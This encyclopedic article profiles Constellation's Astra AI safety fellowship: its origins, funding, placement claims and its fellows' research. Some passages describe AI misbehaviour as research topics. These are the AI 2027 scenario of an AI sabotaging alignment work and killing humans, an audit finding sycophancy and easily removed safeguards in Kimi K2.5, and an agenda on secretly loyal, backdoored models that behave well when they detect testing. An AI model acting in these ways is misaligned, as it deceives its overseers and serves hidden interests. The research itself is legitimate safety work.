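# Constellation's Astra Fellowship and What Its Fellows Went On to Do

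## How the fellowship began, 2023 to early 2024

The Astra Fellowship is a fully funded research program in Berkeley, California, for people who want to start working on AI safety, the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Constellation, the nonprofit that runs the program, calls it its flagship fellowship on its *Astra Fellowship* page. Fellows receive pay to do full-time research for a fixed period, with a senior researcher or strategist as a mentor. The first cohort worked from January to April 2024, the second began in January 2026, and the third began in September 2026. The fellowship is unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google DeepMind's Project Astra, which are AI systems.

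Astra is one of several programs that train people for AI safety work. MATS, a larger mentored research program based mainly in Berkeley and London, is the most similar in design. ARENA, a bootcamp of several weeks in London, teaches the machine learning skills that much of the research requires. All of them are run in the hope that a few weeks or months of training will lead people to do useful work they would not otherwise have done. It is hard to tell from outside whether this happens, partly because many of the people they admit would have done well anyway.

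### From a shared office to a separate nonprofit

Constellation began as an office that Redwood Research created so that staff of "longtermist" organizations, those that give great weight to humanity's long-run future, could share knowledge and work together. Redwood, a Berkeley nonprofit formed in 2021, works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. In an early hiring notice, it listed the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since late 2025) among the organizations whose people often worked in the office.

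Open Philanthropy's *Constellation*, a grant notice from June 2023, says the office had grown to serve roughly 20 organizations and still describes Constellation as a project of Redwood. Constellation became a separate legal entity the same year, according to Cause IQ, a service that compiles nonprofits' tax filings, which also shows that it received $4.34 million from Redwood. In its first year the new entity took in just under $6 million, spent $2.8 million and had 13 employees. In 2024 Redwood gave it another $250,000 in cash and about $430,000 in improvements to the leased premises. Redwood's filing, which Siviq reproduces, describes this as part of "the grant of the Constellation program from Redwood".

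The two organizations kept close ties after the split. Nate Thomas cofounded Redwood and was its chief executive for two years before taking the same job at Constellation. Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* page lists him as chair of Redwood's board. Buck Shlegeris, who was Redwood's chief technology officer early on and later its chief executive, became one of Astra's first mentors.

By the time of the first Astra call, Constellation described itself as a research center for navigating the development of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Running a fellowship fits naturally with running an office, because a newcomer who sits for three months among the staff of 20 organizations meets possible employers every day at lunch.

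### Earlier training programs

The group behind Astra had earlier run the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Habryka and Buck (2021) described a plan to invite about 20 people for three weeks in January 2022, with Redwood and the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure as joint organizers. In the end 28 people took part, according to *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022).

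Bootcamp participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs. They wrote working versions of well-known neural networks from scratch, starting with ResNet, which classifies images, and then the language models BERT and GPT-2. Later sessions covered reinforcement learning and ways of splitting a model's training across several processors. Some participants were surprised at how little of the curriculum dealt specifically with alignment. Shlegeris answered that alignment research on machine learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems directly and apply the knowledge later.

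Redwood also used MLAB to recruit. It hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first round, and made an offer to one more person, who declined. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not have started a job right away, so three was a fair number to hire from the rest. A second round followed at Constellation in August 2022, with space for about 40 people.

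The second program, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), ran in the winter of 2022–23 and paid its participants to do research. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a neural network produce a given behavior. Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022), in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, expected to accept 30 to 50 people for at least a month each. After a week of training, small groups would pick a behavior of a small language model, propose an explanation of how the model does it, and test the explanation with "causal scrubbing", a Redwood algorithm that derives a large set of tests from a proposed explanation. These tests can rule out a bad explanation but cannot prove that an explanation is correct.

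Shlegeris estimated that the research from such a program would repay its dollar cost, but he saw strong reasons to doubt this, since large groups seldom make this kind of progress. The decision to go ahead therefore rested partly on what he called "more boring, capacity-building considerations", such as training people and learning to run big projects. He also doubted how widely the findings would apply, because Redwood had chosen to study behaviors that it expected to be easy to explain. If the main return on a program is trained people, the program has to be judged by what those people do next.

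In a footnote to its 2023 call for Astra, Constellation reported that over 15 participants from its past programs were working on AI safety at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood, Open Philanthropy and two branches of the Alignment Research Center. It did not give the total number of participants. The first MLAB had 28, and the plans for the second MLAB and for REMIX add another 70 to 90 places, so 15 people would be about 13 to 15 percent. That is a rough minimum for the share who went into AI safety work, because some people may have attended more than one program, many were still students, and the footnote excludes anyone who went to a university, a government or another nonprofit. It is also unclear how many of the 15 would have found such jobs without the training, and at least some of them were probably Redwood's own hires.

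### The plan for 2024

The public call for Astra, *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* (AF, billz and colleagues, 2023), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on October 26, 2023, and opened both programs. Astra would give about 20 people the chance to do AI safety research with experienced advisors, as Constellation then called mentors. It would run for twelve weeks, from January 8 to April 1, 2024, though fellows could arrange other start and end dates. Constellation covered housing and travel and paid a stipend, but did not state the amount in the call.

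Applications were due on November 17, about three weeks after the call, which left just over seven weeks to choose the fellows and bring them to Berkeley. Constellation gave the deadline as November 10 in the version it posted on the discussion site LessWrong. It may have extended the deadline and updated only one of the two posts.

The Visiting Researcher Program, also for about 20 people, started on the same day as Astra and ended a month earlier, on March 1. It let people who were already doing research continue their own projects from the Constellation office, meet others in the field and look for collaborators, whereas Astra fellows came to work on a project with a particular advisor. Visiting researchers also had their housing and travel paid, but the call mentioned a stipend only for Astra fellows. Constellation later offered a similar program called Visiting Fellows, for professionals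 who wanted to continue their existing work from Berkeley.

Among the fellows, Henry Sleight worked under Ethan Perez. Constellation lists his topics as model collapse (the decline in quality when models train on the output of other models), introspection, and attacks that get around a model's safeguards, along with defenses against those attacks. Aryan Bhatt worked with Shlegeris. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with Daniel Kokotajlo on a scenario of the near future that later became *AI 2027*. Michael Chen worked with an organization, the evaluation group METR, rather than an individual mentor.

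Constellation appears never to have published the number of fellows in the first cohort or the number of applicants. The only available figure for the cohort's size is the planned "around 20", and the true number could well be a few higher or lower. In a group that small, each person changes the share of fellows who found jobs by about five percentage points. The number of applicants matters too, because a program that accepts one applicant in three selects very different people from one that accepts one in fifty.

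### The first mentors

The best public guide to the Astra advisors' subjects is in the comments under the call by AF and colleagues, where Ryan Kidd of MATS, a competing program, grouped many of them by subject. Four advisors, all known for technical work, were mentoring in both Astra and MATS that winter: Shlegeris, Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans. Perez and Hubinger were researchers at Anthropic. Hubinger had helped develop the theory of how a model might behave well in training while pursuing other goals, and Evans studied honesty and self-knowledge in language models.

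The rest of Kidd's list covered topics that MATS did not that winter. For AI governance, the study of how companies and governments should manage the technology, Astra had Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo, both then at OpenAI, and staff of Open Philanthropy and ARC Evals. ARC Evals, which tested whether models had dangerous abilities, became METR soon afterward. Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, all of Open Philanthropy, offered "worldview investigations", the organization's term for studies of broad questions that a funder's priorities depend on, such as when transformative AI is likely to arrive and how fast progress might be afterward. Rob Long, a philosopher who works on whether AI systems could be conscious, covered AI ethics.

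A fellow in the first cohort might have spent the winter running experiments on language models, estimating how quickly AI could speed up its own development, or writing about policy. Constellation's earlier programs were narrower. MLAB taught engineering, and REMIX pursued one research method, while Astra was also open to people who might never train a model.

Some readers on LessWrong nonetheless found the list narrow. One commenter wrote that most of the advisors seemed to work on interpretability or on evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behavior, or else to think about alignment much as Paul Christiano did. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was a major influence on Redwood and had sat on its board. The commenter thought the list lacked people working on "agent foundations", the search for a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, whose researchers include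 Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. It also lacked, in the commenter's view, people working on the formal models of the world associated with the researcher known as Davidad. But the commenter did not fully share the complaint, because very few people did such work and they might not have been free to advise anyone. Constellation replied that it might add a few more advisors and that some had chosen not to appear on the website.

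The criticism still has some force. People tend to learn what their mentors know, so a fellowship that recruits its mentors from the people already around one office will pass on their views on which problems matter. But a short program has little time to spare, and mentors who worked in the building, or knew it well, could give fellows more attention than distant mentors could.

### What the program cost

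Open Philanthropy paid for at least part of the first cohort. It recommended $617,000 to AI Safety Support, a separate nonprofit, to support Astra participants. It updated the grant amount in July 2024, after the cohort had finished. Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as pairing independent researchers with experienced advisors for a two- to three-month project.

The $617,000 comes to $30,850 for each of the 20 planned fellows, or about $2,600 per fellow per week over the twelve weeks. Nobody outside Constellation knows the actual number of fellows. With 15 fellows, the average would be about $41,000 each, and with 25, about $25,000.

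Even with the right headcount, this would not be the full cost of a fellow, because the grant was for individuals. Fellows also used desks and meeting rooms, and Constellation's staff had to select them and run the program. Advisors gave their time, which in most cases their employers were presumably paying for. Open Philanthropy supported much of this through other, far larger grants. The $3 million grant of June 2023 went toward the office. Two more grants, totaling $16.75 million, were for Constellation's programs and operating expenses, including research, workshops, residencies and fellowships. Open Philanthropy also records a further $3.2 million in general support for Constellation.

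These three sums total almost $23 million, about 37 times the grant for Astra participants. Only a small part of that should be counted as spending on Astra, because the same money kept an office open for people from many organizations and paid for other programs. That part raises the cost per fellow above $31,000, if there were 20 fellows, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much because no public document gives Astra's share.

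Besides funding the program, Open Philanthropy had some staff working from the Constellation office and at least three serving as Astra advisors. Constellation also counted jobs at Open Philanthropy among the successes of its earlier programs. Cotra, one of these advisors, sat on Redwood's board until August 2024. Such overlaps were hard to avoid in a field as small as AI safety was in 2023, and an employer who has watched someone work for three months has good grounds for hiring them. Still, the people who paid for the program, taught in it and later hired from it were to a considerable extent the same.

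## What became of the first cohort, 2024 to 2025

Constellation's main claim for Astra is that over 80 percent of the first cohort went into full-time AI safety work. Constellation appears never to have published the count behind this figure, and it has worded the claim in three ways that measure different things.

### The 80 percent claim

In a job advertisement posted on August 28, 2025, Constellation wrote that over 80 percent of the first cohort had "transitioned to full-time roles at top AI safety organizations". Under this wording, a fellow who joined METR in April 2024 and left six months later would count, but one who joined an obscure nonprofit would not. It is unclear whether the figure includes fellows who already worked in AI safety before the fellowship and so had no transition to make.

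On its program page for the 2026 cohort, Constellation wrote instead that over 80 percent "are now working full-time in AI safety roles". This figure counts fellows who hold such a job on a particular day, so it would exclude a fellow who joined METR and later left the field, but include one who found a safety job two years later through another program. The page has no date, so readers cannot tell which day "now" means. Constellation used almost the same words in its calls for the fall 2026 cohort, including *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*.

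In April 2026 bruce, announcing the new round on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that 80 percent of "our first cohort" had "landed" full-time AI safety roles after Astra. That includes anyone who has found such a job since the program, at any kind of organization, even if they have since left it. This share can only rise with time, unlike the share now working in the field, which can fall as fellows leave. bruce also wrote 80 percent without "over", a difference that matters in a small group because 16 fellows out of 20 would be exactly 80 percent.

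The three statements could all be true, but Constellation more likely counted once and reworded the result, because the job advertisement and the program page list the same seven employers: Redwood, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and the US and UK government AI safety institutes. If so, the "now" in the 2026 calls refers to the summer of 2025 or earlier.

As with the size of the cohort, Constellation does not seem to have published the date of the count, how it collected the information or what it counts as an AI safety role. Any of these could change the figure a good deal. For example, if 17 of 20 fellows answered a survey and 14 of them had safety jobs, that would be 82 percent of those who answered but only 70 percent of the cohort. People could also reasonably disagree about whether to count a doctoral student, the manager of a training program, or a researcher at an AI company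 whose work is only partly about safety.

If the cohort had the planned 20 fellows, "over 80 percent" means at least 17 of them, or 85 percent. If Constellation traced everyone, this figure has no sampling error as a measure of the first cohort, but it has a lot as a predictor of how later cohorts will do. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, runs from about 64 to 95 percent. The assumed cohort size makes little difference, since 13 of 15 fellows would give about 62 to 96 percent and 21 of 25 about 65 to 94 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, because later fellows may differ from the first ones and face a different job market.

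### Where the fellows went

Outsiders can follow the careers of seven members of the first cohort. Constellation chose testimonials from six of them for its website, and the seventh now works at Constellation, so these seven are likely to be among the program's better outcomes.

Michael Chen's case shows most clearly what the program contributed. Chen worked with METR during the fellowship, joined its policy team immediately afterward, and told Constellation that taking part "directly led to my current role". METR might have hired Chen anyway, but Astra served as a three-month work trial, with no obvious salary cost to METR.

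Aryan Bhatt's path to Redwood Research was similar but perhaps slower. Bhatt learned a lot about doing research from Buck Shlegeris and says this "eventually" led to a job at Redwood, where Bhatt now runs a team. Redwood had hired from its own bootcamp before Astra existed, so the fellowship was probably one of several ways Redwood could have found a researcher like Bhatt.

Martín Soto became a member of the technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute. In a testimonial, Soto expresses gratitude for "endless conversations" at Constellation, on subjects from theoretical alignment to governance, but does not credit Astra with the job. Soto would count toward the 80 percent under any of the three wordings, but the testimonial is weak evidence that the fellowship changed where Soto ended up working.

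Felix Binder came from cognitive science and is now a research scientist at Meta. Binder told Constellation, "I likely would not be where I am today" without its community and Astra. This is the most direct statement from any of the seven about what would have happened otherwise, though people are not very reliable judges of that. Meta is also missing from Constellation's list of employers, and whether Binder's job counts as AI safety depends on the unpublished definition.

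Henry Sleight, a fellow under Ethan Perez, went on to build up MATS's London program and work closely with its mentors at Anthropic. Sleight then joined Constellation's staff to run special projects. Counting only research and policy jobs would leave Sleight out, even though someone who helps many researchers do better work may be more useful than one more researcher.

The remaining two, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, helped found an organization. If 17 of the 20 fellows found safety jobs and these seven are among them, there is no public account of the other ten, or of the three who did something else. Those three might have left the field, gone back to university or failed to find work, and each would suggest a different problem with the program. Without a comparison group, it is also impossible to tell how many of the 17 would have found such jobs anyway.

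### The scenario that became AI 2027

The best-known work from the first cohort is *AI 2027*, a fictional but detailed forecast of how AI might overtake humans within a few years. Lifland and Dean trace both the scenario and their partnership with Daniel Kokotajlo to Astra.

Press accounts put the start of the partnership later. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo teamed up with Lifland after leaving OpenAI in 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI, to write a promised sequel to a 2021 scenario. But in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland dates the first draft to early 2024, during the fellowship. He wrote most of that draft, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of the year. Dean worked part-time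 on the forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The accounts are consistent if the scenario began during Astra and the organization was founded afterward.

It is hard to judge how much of this would have happened without Astra. Kokotajlo had wanted to write a sequel for years, and Lifland already had a strong record as a forecaster and had helped found another forecasting organization. The two could easily have met some other way. Still, the fellowship gave them time to work together early on, and that work produced a first draft.

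The scenario, published in April 2025, opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents. By early 2026, AI speeds up algorithmic progress at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, by 50 percent. In early 2027 its systems come close to automating all programming, and China steals the company's leading model. AI then improves itself so quickly that within about a year it is far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging their alignment research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

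AI 2027 has two endings. In the one the team thought more likely, the company keeps racing, the AI comes to control almost everything, and in 2030 it kills nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down slightly and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not find one that seemed realistic because it required too much political cooperation.

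The title misled some readers about what the authors believed. When the writing began, the scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought there was an even chance of such AI. His median had moved later by the time of publication, but shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, so the authors kept the dates. In November 2025 they added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely single year and still put most of the probability on later years.

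Lifland and Dean are still on the seven-person core team of the AI Futures Project. The project now publishes its members' forecasts as probability distributions over the date when AI will fully automate software engineering. It has also written a newer scenario, *AI 2040*, with five plans on different timelines. As of December 2026, the decisive year of the first scenario has not begun, so its boldest predictions remain untested.

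### Can language models introspect?

Binder's Astra project asked whether a language model can learn things about itself that its training data does not reveal. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) states that Binder did the work as part of the fellowship. The paper appeared six months after the cohort ended. Its authors include two Astra fellows (Binder and Sleight) and three Astra advisors (Owain Evans, Perez and Rob Long). Evans had the original idea. Binder wrote the research proposal and built the first version of most experiments. James Chua, who was not at Constellation, ran most of the experiments and trained the final models.

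The researchers further trained a model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behavior. A typical question gave the model a prompt and asked what the second character of its answer would be. They then trained a different model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behavior, and tested both on new sets of prompts without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so if Llama knew only what the examples had taught it, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's answers at least as well as Llama did.

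Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4 percent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time. More examples did not close the gap. In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, without teaching it anything about how it had changed. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time.

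Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its answer internally and then identify the property it was asked about. This would explain why self-prediction failed for long answers. Models predicted the length of their responses, or the sentiment of a movie review they would write, no better than if they had always guessed the most common result. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints or challenges would sway their answers. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent. This seriously limits the method's use for AI safety, because being swayed by users is the kind of fault that it would be most useful for a model to report.

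Later studies disagree about whether the advantage is general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behavior were more useful for predicting it than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on questions about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and found that each could learn to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. Size may account for part of the disagreement, since Binder and colleagues had found an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in the weaker GPT-3.5. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that an outside model predicted a model's future behavior better than the model itself did when both were given the same record of its past behavior.

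Researchers also disagree about what a real advantage would mean. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model might predict itself better than another model can because the two had different training data or learn in different ways. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but does not accept that these experiments show models are aware of their own processing. The original result was useful because several of these later studies adopted its test, but the evidence for introspection remains mixed.

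### Does training on AI output ruin later models?

Sleight's work as a fellow included a study of model collapse over successive generations of models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) does not mention Astra, and the link comes from Sleight's staff biography at Constellation. The paper appeared in April 2024, the month the cohort ended. Most of its authors were at Stanford, and Sleight was one of four who gave Constellation as their affiliation. Model collapse is less specific to AI safety than introspection, because any company that trains models on web text has reason to care about it.

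Many earlier studies had replaced the old data with new AI output at each generation. On the web, however, human writing stays online as AI output accumulates. The researchers therefore compared replacing the data with accumulating it. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. Errors on the test stories grew with every generation when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they kept everything.

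Part of the difference might have come from the accumulating case having more data. To check this, the researchers let the replacement datasets grow at the same rate but filled them only with AI output. The models still got worse, though more slowly. For models that generate images of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

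Linear regression is a simple case that shows why keeping the old data helps. If each generation has T data points, d input variables and noise with variance σ², the expected error of the first model is σ²d/(T − d − 1). When new data replace the old, each generation adds its full noise, so after n generations the error is n times as large. When data accumulate, generation i supplies only 1/i of the pool, which reduces the effect of its noise on the squared error to 1/i². The total error is then the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original if data are replaced and about 1.55 times if they accumulate.

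*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this by finding that mixing real and AI-generated data generally does not prevent collapse, but the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean errors that grow without limit, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares models trained on a mixture with models trained on the same amount of real data alone. If a model's error levels off at 1.64 times its original level, the model has not collapsed in the first sense, but its error is still substantially higher.

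*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) challenged the first cohort's result more directly. It studied models fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. Accumulating data prevents collapse in models that are sufficiently well behaved mathematically, but others collapse severely even when they keep all the original data. The result therefore holds for an important class of models, but not for all. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists accumulating real data among the ways to reduce the problem.

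## The relaunch and the two cohorts of 2026

Astra's first cohort finished on April 1, 2024, and its second started on January 5, 2026, about 21 months later. Constellation does not appear to have explained the gap. When it advertised the new round in August 2025, it wrote that AI was advancing faster than any technology in history and that the world "remains underprepared for its risks", but this reason would have applied equally a year earlier. Outsiders cannot tell whether Constellation lacked the money or staff for a second round, or wanted to see how the first fellows got on.

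### The January cohort

Constellation took applications from August 28 to September 26, 2025, and sent acceptances on November 6. Evans, who had advised fellows in 2024 and was mentoring again, gave the deadline on his website as October 10, so Constellation may have extended it. Successful applicants had two months to prepare, whereas in 2023 only about seven weeks passed between the application deadline and the first day. The extra time probably helped people who had to give notice at work or get a visa.

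The main program ran until March 31, with an optional extension to the end of June. The extension dealt with a weakness of the 2024 program, which lasted twelve weeks, seldom long enough to finish a research paper. Binder's paper, for example, took another six months.

Fellows received a stipend of $8,400 a month, and those doing empirical research had a budget of about $15,000 a month for computing power. Constellation paid for housing in 2024 but does not list it among the 2026 benefits, so fellows presumably pay their rent in Berkeley from the stipend.

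### The fall cohort

Constellation announced the third cohort on April 13, 2026, two weeks into the second cohort's extension. This time it offered a single five-month program. Granted AI, a grants database that copied the official call, gives the dates as September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Most fellows work in Berkeley, but those based in the UK can use a second site at the London Initiative for Safe AI.

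The cohort has two streams. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, fellows in that stream do machine learning research on subjects such as alignment, model evaluation, and AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. Their host organizations propose projects, and each fellow settles on one with a mentor. In the strategy and governance stream, most fellows work on their mentor's research priorities.

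Empirical applicants go through an initial screening, a coding test, work tests and an interview. Strategy applicants take no coding test, and mentors set their own work tests or ask for writing samples before the interview. Both streams require at least two references, and Constellation encourages applicants to include one from its own network "when possible". The process was slow for at least some applicants. On June 2, a month after the deadline, one asked under Constellation's announcement whether anyone had heard back.

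Selectors can more easily trust a reference from someone they know, but asking for one favors people who already have friends in AI safety. Constellation says on its main program page that applicants need no prior experience in the field, though it asks applicants to the strategy stream for "strong familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI".

A small number of strategy fellows have no mentor and are supported by Constellation's own staff instead. Constellation reserves this independent route for people with several years of full-time work in AI safety who want to take on a neglected problem. It is especially interested in broad strategy for AI safety, ways to stop a few people from using AI to concentrate power, and work to get strategic ideas adopted inside governments or AI companies. This route is close to a research grant that includes office space, and quite different from the fellowship's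 original purpose of bringing newcomers into the field.

### Why Constellation added a strategy stream

Constellation justified the new stream by what employers had told it. In April 2026, it reported that the organizations in its building consistently look for strong strategic thinking and "high agency" when they hire. Strategic thinking here means the ability to work out from trends in AI what might go wrong and what the field most needs, and high agency roughly means initiative. Even candidates from established AI safety programs often had too little of either for a full-time job.

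It also wanted strategists who would see their ideas put into practice. One of its models was Redwood, which developed the idea of AI control and then gave talks, held conferences and advised AI companies on how to use it.

Constellation is well placed to hear such complaints because it houses many of the employers. But it gave no figures, and employers in most fields say they want more initiative from applicants. It is also hard to know how much initiative a fellowship can teach. The call asks for people who are already "highly agentic" and able to work on "difficult and unscoped problems", so many fellows who leave with these qualities will have arrived with them.

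Constellation said it hoped to attract junior people, including MATS alumni, and mid-career professionals from policy, law and national security. A researcher who goes from MATS to Astra to a job could therefore count as a success for both programs.

### The mentors

Constellation's page lists 11 mentors for empirical research and 34 for strategy and governance. Three of these mentors were fellows in the first cohort. Aryan Bhatt mentors empirical research at Redwood, and Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean mentor strategy at the AI Futures Project.

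Coefficient Giving, which under its old name paid for much of Constellation's work, supplies 13 of the 34 strategy mentors. The Safe AI Forum supplies the next most, with five. Grantmakers have to think about strategy all the time, and fellows who want to become grantmakers have an unusual chance to be mentored by them. Having so many mentors from Coefficient Giving also increases the overlap between funder and mentors that already existed in 2024.

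The empirical list is concentrated too. Three of its 11 mentors take part through fellowships run by their own companies. Of the remaining eight, five work at Redwood, two at Evans's research group Truthful AI, and one at SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Evans wrote on his website that his group expected to hire some of its fellows, as METR had hired Michael Chen.

### The direct cost of a fellow

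The stipend comes to $42,000 over five months. A strategy fellow can also spend $2,000 on travel to workshops and conferences, for a total of $44,000. An empirical fellow can use up to $75,000 of computing power, for a total of up to $117,000, though a fellow who runs small experiments may cost much less.

The fall program lasts about 21 weeks, so these totals come to roughly $2,100 a week for a strategy fellow and up to $5,700 for an empirical one. The 2024 grant for Astra participants came to about $2,600 a week per fellow if there were 20 fellows, though it may have had to cover housing as well. Strategy fellows therefore seem to cost no more than their predecessors did, and most of the new spending is on computing.

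A January fellow who left after three months cost $25,200 in stipend and up to about $45,000 in computing. One who stayed six months cost twice as much, up to about $140,000 in total.

None of these sums includes the office, the shared meals or the mentors' time. Each fall fellow also meets a research manager every week. Constellation lists eight people on its research programs staff, but they divide their time among several fellowships.

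### A safety test of Kimi K2.5

The work by 2026 fellows that Constellation advertises most prominently is an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it. In *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026) called it probably the best large open-weight model available that April. The researchers compared it with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, and two leading American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

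They found that Kimi K2.5 had about the same "dual-use" capabilities, which can serve harmful as well as useful ends, as the American models, but refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It did worse than the American models on cybersecurity tasks but much better than DeepSeek. The researchers also showed that someone could remove the model's safeguards cheaply.

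The largest gap was in an automated audit of the models' behavior. Kimi K2.5 scored substantially worse than both American models on misaligned behavior, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and compliance with harmful instructions. It also refused more questions about sensitive Chinese political topics than the American models, though fewer than DeepSeek. Clark noted that there was no matching test on sensitive Western topics, which makes it hard to tell political censorship from differences in the models' cultural knowledge.

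Clark took the results as support for the idea that less capable models are less safe, since DeepSeek's problems were more severe than Kimi's. Four models are too few to establish this, and Kimi K2.5 is evidence against it, because it was about as capable as the American models in dangerous areas but did much worse in the audit. So the effort each company puts into safety training probably matters a good deal.

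It is unclear how much of the evaluation was Astra's. Constellation credits it to "previous fellows through Astra" without naming them. Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, lists the researchers' affiliations, which include Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program and eight universities. The evaluation was independent of Moonshot but not of its competitors, since some of the team came through a fellowship run by Anthropic, which made one of the comparison models.

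### Astra and the company fellowships

This kind of overlap is built into how Constellation works, because the team that supports Astra also supports the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship. The three Astra mentors who take part through company programs are Joe Benton of Anthropic and Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak of OpenAI. An author who lists Constellation as an affiliation could have been in any of the three programs or visiting on other terms, so counting all such papers as Astra's would overstate what its fellows produced.

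There is a little evidence that the fellowship's closeness to the companies has not made its fellows reluctant to criticize them. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable, Mahajan posted comments on behalf of a group of Astra fellows. They liked the company's plan for regular risk reports but thought that six months between reports was far too long. They worried that Anthropic would not pause even when some of its own people thought it should, and many were "much more nervous about working for Anthropic" than before. Mahajan later added, speaking personally, that few of them had ever expected the company to pause, but that they had lost trust in its decisions.

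The group was self-selected and of unknown size, and people who are nervous about an employer may still accept its job offer. Still, if a future count shows fewer Astra fellows at Anthropic, the reason may be that some of them decided against working there.

### Secretly loyal AI

Joe Kwon's research agenda is easier to attribute, because Constellation named Kwon as a current fellow in April 2026. The agenda is about "secret loyalties". Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that a model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. The actor could be a company executive or a foreign government.

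Kwon and his coauthors classify secret loyalties by how broad the conditions are that activate them and by how much freedom the model has in what it does. The narrowest condition is a trigger chosen in advance, such as a certain phrase. Under the broadest conditions, the model continually evaluates whether the situation offers an opportunity. Its freedom ranges from one fixed action to anything it judges helpful. For example, a model that inserts the same flaw into a program whenever a code word appears is narrow in both respects, while one that quietly looks for chances to help its principal and chooses its own methods is broad in both. Testers might stumble on a fixed trigger, but a model that picks its moments could behave perfectly whenever it detects signs of a test.

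The agenda proposes five lines of research. One is building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a secret loyalty so they can study it. Another is measuring how well existing defenses work against them. The paper's title calls the threat "serious but addressable". The evidence so far is mostly for the narrow kind of secret loyalty, and MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* page says catastrophic ones may become possible.

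The agenda took shape during the fellowship. On February 12, five weeks after the program began, Kwon posted on LessWrong about how secret loyalties differ from ordinary backdoors. Four more posts followed that month, on subjects such as planting a loyalty through a model's training data and whether monitoring would catch it. The full agenda appeared on May 13. Its coauthors include Evans, Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, who all advised the first cohort, and Ryan Greenblatt and Dave Banerjee, who are listed as mentors for the fall.

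Kwon's case is ambiguous evidence of what Astra does for a career. He already worked in the field. The Center for AI Policy's *Joe Kwon* page lists him as a technical policy analyst and includes his articles from early 2025, and he and Evans had posted about a forecasting paper in 2022. He has since joined the research staff of Guidelight AI Standards, according to MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)* page, and he and Lamerton now lead a MATS stream on secret loyalties. Astra may have changed what he works on more than whether he works on AI safety. That change could also be valuable, but a placement rate would not measure it.

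### Other work by the January fellows
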